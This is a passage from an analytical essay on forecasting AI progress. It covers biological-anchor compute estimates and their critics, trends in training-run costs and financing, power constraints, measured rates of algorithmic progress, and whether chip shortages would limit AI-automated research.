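
years to wait = D ÷ g

If D is three higher than estimated, the wait is three years longer when g is 1 and nearly eight years longer when g is 0.39, Cotra's rate after 2025. An error in g scales the whole wait, so it matters most for the systems that need the most computing. Replacing Cotra's rates with recent ones makes the short-horizon date seven years earlier and the evolution date 22 years earlier.

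The delay also depends on which trends continue:

| Trends that continue | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the system needs 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 9.9 times | 3 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.1 times | 5 years |
| Spending and hardware | 3.3 times | 6 years |
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | 21 years |

Spending can't grow at this rate for long. From $1 billion at the start of 2027, it would pass 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, in 2033.

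### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay against biological anchors, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the method was flawed from the start, partly because he didn't trust the anchors and partly because he expected new approaches to AI that a smooth trend in efficiency wouldn't predict.

The distrust of the anchors has a good theoretical basis, because two programs with the same output can have vastly different running times. The amount of computation that evolution or a brain used is therefore not a minimum for a different design, and it is a maximum only if researchers know how to reproduce the process on a computer.

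*Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, reports that Yudkowsky also pointed to the failure of similar earlier forecasts. He thought the roboticist Hans Moravec went wrong by leaving out the computation needed for training. When Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested a training anchor of his own, he put it somewhere between the computation of a human childhood and that of evolution. By Cotra's unadjusted figures, that is roughly 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a range wide enough to allow almost any price.

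*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build transformative AI and how estimates of computation relate to an overall forecast. Cotra asked when one brute-force method, training a single enormous model, would become affordable. Somebody may find a cheaper way first, so on this reading 2050 is closer to a cautious upper estimate than to a prediction.

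Yudkowsky also argued that AI should arrive before the 2050s, because if existing methods would take that long, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers him broadly right about the early date, but finds that existing methods have improved quickly and mostly predictably, and that no new approach of the kind he expected had appeared by 2026.

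The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast amounts to an assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper, since after enough decades of falling prices even repeating evolution becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. The main objection has mattered little so far because hardware prices have fallen roughly as Cotra expected, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was the input that failed.

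It is hard to say how much the anchors themselves contributed. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date as Cotra's average, because the extreme anchors cancel out. The choice of weights therefore matters less, but this isn't evidence that the brain is the right comparison, and nobody can check R until someone trains a transformative model.

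Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a very wide range for the requirement but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical in forecasts. Using a range of values for g would have made a much earlier date look less surprising.

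### Extrapolating what developers spend

A forecast of spending alone doesn't need R. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computation at the time of its release. The amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final run grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud rental prices gave 2.5 times. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend reaches

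$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

by the start of 2027. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be about $560 million or $2.3 billion. Without the models that Google trained on TPUs, whose costs are less certain, growth was about three times a year, which leads to $2.6 billion.

GPT-4.5, from early 2025, allows a partial check of the trend. The trend implies an amortized cost of about $220 million by that date, or roughly $440 million at cloud prices. Epoch AI estimates from rental prices that GPT-4.5 cost $390 million. That is close to the cloud-price figure, but the estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

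Other forecasts for the same period were further off. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. OpenAI spent only about $500 million that year on the final runs of all its released models. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was also too high, by a factor of about 2.5 if GPT-4.5 was the largest run.

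*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a tournament that ended in October 2022. The participants included superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than the estimated cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months after the tournament.

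The prediction for 2027 is harder to check without published costs. If OpenAI spends $19 billion on research compute in 2026 and divides it as it did in 2024, its largest run would cost about $1.5 billion at rental prices. The amortized cost would be around $750 million, somewhat below the trend. But OpenAI may well have changed how it divides its spending, and the largest run doesn't necessarily grow every year, as GPT-5 showed.

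The up-front price of the hardware has grown slightly faster than the amortized cost, at 2.5 times a year. Extending this trend from the $800 million that GPT-4's hardware cost gives a cluster worth about $400 billion at the start of 2030, more than half of what the largest cloud companies combined were on course to invest in 2026. The 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.1 to 3.0, gives a range of $120 billion to $1.4 trillion. At the earlier figure of $26 billion of equipment per gigawatt, a $400 billion cluster would need about 16 gigawatts, the output of 16 large nuclear reactors.

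### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that other companies had borrowed nearly $50 billion for the plan, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

Most of the money pays for accelerators. Investors led by the fund manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the machines. Broadcom, a chip company that gains when developers use more TPUs, covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

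| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

On $24 billion, the difference between 5.75% and 8.5% is $660 million a year. Broadcom's support is probably worth less than that, because A2 investors also get their money back before B investors do.

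A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack rents and passes on to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack can't pay. The $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest, so lenders evidently see some risk, perhaps of construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Investors agreed to much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue rose to an annual rate of more than $47 billion in May 2026, which supports that conclusion.

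The case for later years is weaker. Broadcom supported 87% of the money for accelerators in the first deal. It and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, that would take up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to support about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportion. A fall in demand for AI could also make several developers default at once, when used accelerators would sell for little.

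Anthropic has committed itself to growth. Its purchase commitments and leases through 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year.

### Power

Electricity costs little compared with the rest of a data centre, but getting a large grid connection can delay even a fully funded project. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and Fluidstack could build faster by working with several developers that already controlled sites with power connections and permits. The five sites provide 1.43 gigawatts in total, and the largest provides 0.43. A 16-gigawatt cluster would need about eleven times as much power as all five combined.

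If a power shortage limited spending growth to 1.2 times a year instead of 2.4, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year, and the genome anchor's date would move from 2030 to 2032. This assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year even though researchers would have less hardware for testing them.

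## Whether better algorithms can replace hardware

A developer that can't get more chips can still try to get more out of the ones it has. But algorithms can keep improving threefold a year during a power shortage only if researchers don't need ever more computation to find the improvements or to make them work.

### A better algorithm can be longer or shorter

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express it as a function f. A new algorithm improves on an old one by a factor of f(C) if

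new algorithm with C ÷ f(C) FLOP performs as well as old algorithm with C FLOP

This definition doesn't include the lengths of the two programs, and a better program can be longer or shorter than the one it replaces. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's weights, needs extra code to choose the weights but saves about half of the computation. RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range, leaves out a step of the method it replaced, so it shortens the code slightly and saves a little computation.

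A change that hardly touches the code has saved more than either. With a given budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in the budget on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To follow the newer advice, a developer changes two numbers in the settings. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this reduces the computation by a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. At the earlier price of $2.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, the cost falls from about $29,000 to $7,700. (This assumes that developers had really followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.)

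Small savings also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 changes have made the training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4% per change. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work and cost $2,500. At that rate the 33-fold gain cost around $880,000, and most of the time went into ideas that failed. A 1% saving is worth at least $2,500 on a training run that costs $250,000 or more, if it also works on that model.

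### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of AI's improvement comes from extra computation and attribute the rest to algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assume that

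capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in size but share a training method, and they had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

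e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The three families disagree, though. The two older ones imply 5-fold and 4-fold progress, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, because computation seems to help its models less, so algorithms must account for more of the improvement. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives much higher figures. For each capability level that some model has already reached, it finds the later models that reached that level with less computation than any before, and fits a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across all levels is a 16-fold fall in the computation needed per year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement gives a 60-fold fall.

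Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation. A distilled model's FLOP count doesn't include the computation that went into the leader's model, so Ho and colleagues excluded such models. Developers also learn to prepare their models for well-known benchmarks.

A rate of 60 times a year is hard to believe over several years. At that rate, matching GPT-4's $40 million final training run would have cost less than $1,000 by October 2025. That month, it cost about $300 to train Karpathy's nanochat to do slightly better than GPT-2. Nanochat is a teaching program, not built to set efficiency records, but GPT-4 is far more capable than GPT-2. MIRI's author expects a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

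In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who was lead author on the sixfold estimate, gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He is suspicious of such numbers, though. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would mean that its methods were about a million times more efficient, yet the two programs don't look that different.

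Ho thinks that much of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Developers filter their text more carefully than they used to, write synthetic examples for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data and training environments. If he is right, developers buy part of this progress from outside suppliers, and that part adds little to the length of the training program.

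### Gains that appear only at large scale

The other explanation is that some improvements save more computation in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, mostly with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and removing modern improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

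By contrast, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the LSTM that grew with the size of the run, from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives an advantage of 352 times. Multiplying that by 3.7 for the better balance of model size and data and by about 2.6 for everything else gives a total of 3,360. The transformer and the better balance, whose gains both depend on the size of the run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

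*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study, estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023, or roughly threefold a year. It attributed only about a fifth of nine years' progress to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues, using the same kind of scale, attribute 72% of progress to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Cost after three years of a run that costs $220 million now |
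|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | $24 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main phase of training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | $8 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 times | $1 million |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10 times | $220,000 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | $1,000–54,000 |

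The evidence for scale dependence relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 352 applies to runs 100,000 times larger than any Gundlach and colleagues tried. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, the scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain. But Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training computation, which fits the data explanation better.

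If most gains depend on scale, the fivefold growth in the power-shortage scenario is too optimistic. Suppose that 88% of a threefold yearly gain from algorithms comes from using larger runs. If computation grows only 1.7 times a year instead of 3.3, the gain from algorithms also falls to about 1.7 times a year, and effective compute grows less than threefold a year.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at about twofold, because the training runs grow without any new algorithms.

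### Claude Opus on 1946 hardware

MIT FutureTech holds the algorithm fixed and changes the hardware. It assumes that a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus takes 10^26 FLOP and asks what that much computation would have cost Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on the ENIAC, a US Army computer from 1946.

The ENIAC cost $487,000 to build, ran for nine years and performed 500 operations a second. It drew 150 kilowatts at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds about $237,000 for electricity. If it had never stopped, it would have performed 1.4 × 10^11 operations in those nine years. Training the model would have taken 700 trillion ENIACs. At today's prices they would cost $9 × 10^21, about 70 million times the world's yearly economic output. This estimate ignores the memory that training would need, and the ENIAC could store only twenty numbers at a time.

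| Hardware | Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $9 × 10^21 |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012 | $12 billion |
| Rented Nvidia H100 chips, 2026 | $105 million |

The price fell by a factor of about 700 billion between 1946 and 2012. (The essay's figure of 719 trillion doesn't match its own dollar amounts.) It fell by another factor of 114 by 2026. The training program has the same number of bits in every row.

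If algorithms improved by a factor of 3,360 to 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, reaching the same performance with 2012 algorithms on 2026 chips would cost $350 billion to $2.3 trillion. Using today's algorithms on 2012 chips would cost $12 billion. So better algorithms have saved more than better chips since 2012, although chips mattered far more before then. The gains from algorithms assume large training runs, which developers could afford only because chips had become so cheap.

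MIT FutureTech argues that slow hardware also held back the ideas themselves. Shannon described predicting the next piece of a text from the preceding ones in 1948, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented an artificial neuron in 1957. Researchers discovered backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight, several times before it came into general use in the 1980s. With faster computers, researchers could have seen much earlier which of these ideas worked.

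### Researchers and chips in one formula

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. For research compute K and research labour L, both set to 1 at the start,

output = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits the result. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

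Suppose that labour increases tenfold, compute stays the same and both have a weight of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

Even with unlimited labour the second term only shrinks to zero, so output never exceeds 2.

AI could increase labour far more than tenfold. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. The table applies the formula, which is simpler than their model, to both the tenfold and the 900-fold increase.

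| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

The row for 0.83 comes from an example that Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where any number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress at most about 30 times. Thirty years of progress in one year would still be an upheaval. The limit also depends heavily on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.83, reducing the weight of compute from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the limit from 32 to 1,024.

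### What four companies' choices reveal

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. As chips got cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought more compute per employee. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

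One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. It is based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They then redefined one input as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier run that a company could afford, because a chip-hour covers less of an experiment when frontier models are larger. Chips got cheaper, but frontier runs grew faster, so each of these experiments became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers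 are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate reflects little except changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

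The answer matters a great deal for what happens if AI can do the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × (research output)^λ

where A is the present quality of the algorithms, φ describes whether earlier progress makes new progress easier or harder, λ is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so progress feeds back into labour. With an elasticity above 1, progress keeps accelerating if φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier studies consider possible. With an elasticity below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

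### The case that chips limit automated research

The argument for a hardware limit goes like this:

1. Finding better training methods takes both thinking and experiments.
2. The experiments have to be fairly close in size to a frontier run, because small ones can't show which methods will work at full scale.
3. Beyond some point, more thinking therefore can't replace missing experiments.
4. Companies can add AI researchers much faster than they can add chips.
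5. So automating research speeds up progress for a while, and then the supply of chips sets the pace.

The second premise has the best evidence. The transformer's advantage looked modest in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some improvements of this kind did little or made performance worse before researchers scaled them up. A laboratory limited to small tests could therefore reject an algorithm as important as the transformer. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete for hardware with the experiments they design.

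If the third premise refers to raw computation, history is a problem for it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, so in 2012 it was around a hundred millionth of its 2025 level. If research compute was smaller by the same factor, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights in 2025 would put research output in 2012 at least 50 million times lower, no matter how many researchers there were. Even if ideas were easier to find then, progress in 2012 can't have been that slow. Someone who believes in the limit can answer that experiments in 2012 were also tiny, and that their size relative to the frontier is what counts. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole argument depend on the second premise.

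### The case that AI researchers can work around it

The opposing argument starts from the same shortage of chips:

1. AI researchers will be cheap and numerous compared with experiments.
2. They can use the extra thinking to choose better experiments and to learn more from small ones.
3. More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the same chips allow more of them.
4. Human researchers favoured methods that work at large scale because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, AI researchers would look for methods that suit it.
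5. So progress can continue, and even accelerate, without new hardware.

The third premise is true only if the goal stays the same. If better algorithms halve the computation each run needs, a company that wants to match an existing model can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. But if it uses the savings to train a better frontier model, experiments at the frontier take as much hardware as before. Whitfill and Wu make this point, which makes the argument depend more on the second premise. In their model, a laboratory that can predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the hardware needed for one at full scale. The number of useful experiments on fixed hardware therefore grows if AI researchers keep getting better at such predictions, but not if they are only as good as human researchers.

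Cunningham and colleagues examine the fourth premise with two simple models. In one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the other, it is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T both start at 1 and researchers make the algorithms a thousand times better, capability rises to 1,000 in the first model but stays at 1 in the second. Compute must then grow tenfold for capability in the second model to reach 100. The second model is an extreme case of what Gundlach and colleagues found. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed algorithms that depend on more compute because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, although university laboratories already do so to some extent.

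Early evidence on whether AI can do algorithm research cheaply is mixed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up NanoGPT training further. The models found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while paying people continued to bring gains. The models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy improvements were gone. The test is also weak evidence about whether AI could make larger discoveries such as the transformer.

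### How close research is to accelerating itself

Cunningham and colleagues also work out how much AI has to help researchers before progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks like the scale from Ho and colleagues. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

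They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They put the last factor at 6.5, so the index rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times more efficient. The middle factor, the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra index point, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

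Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to grow as models improve, so they don't rule out acceleration soon.

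Ho argues that calculations of this kind use too low a rate of algorithmic progress. With tenfold progress a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%. But this exaggerates the effect of a higher rate, because in Ho and colleagues' data a high rate of progress goes with a low estimate of how much computation helps, and the condition multiplies the two. Switching from the Llama 2 estimate to the Llama 3.1 one raises the yearly rate from 4 to 20 but lowers the threshold by only about a third. The gain in research effort per point affects this forecast more, since it varies about fourfold between the surveys. In the Forethought example, the result depends mostly on the elasticity and the weight of compute.

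The 15% threshold also applies only to the present moment. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 1% more labour raises output by 0.5% at first. After labour has grown tenfold on the same chips, another 1% raises output by only 0.09%. A company could therefore pass the threshold and soon fall below it again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this difficulty by leaving out compute shortages and covering only when AI can replace human thinking, so its results can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

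Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are too weak and that companies should test the question directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Doubling is probably too small a change to tell us much. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply output by 1.8 or 4.3, a much clearer difference, but hardly any manager has seen such an increase without a large increase in chips at the same time.
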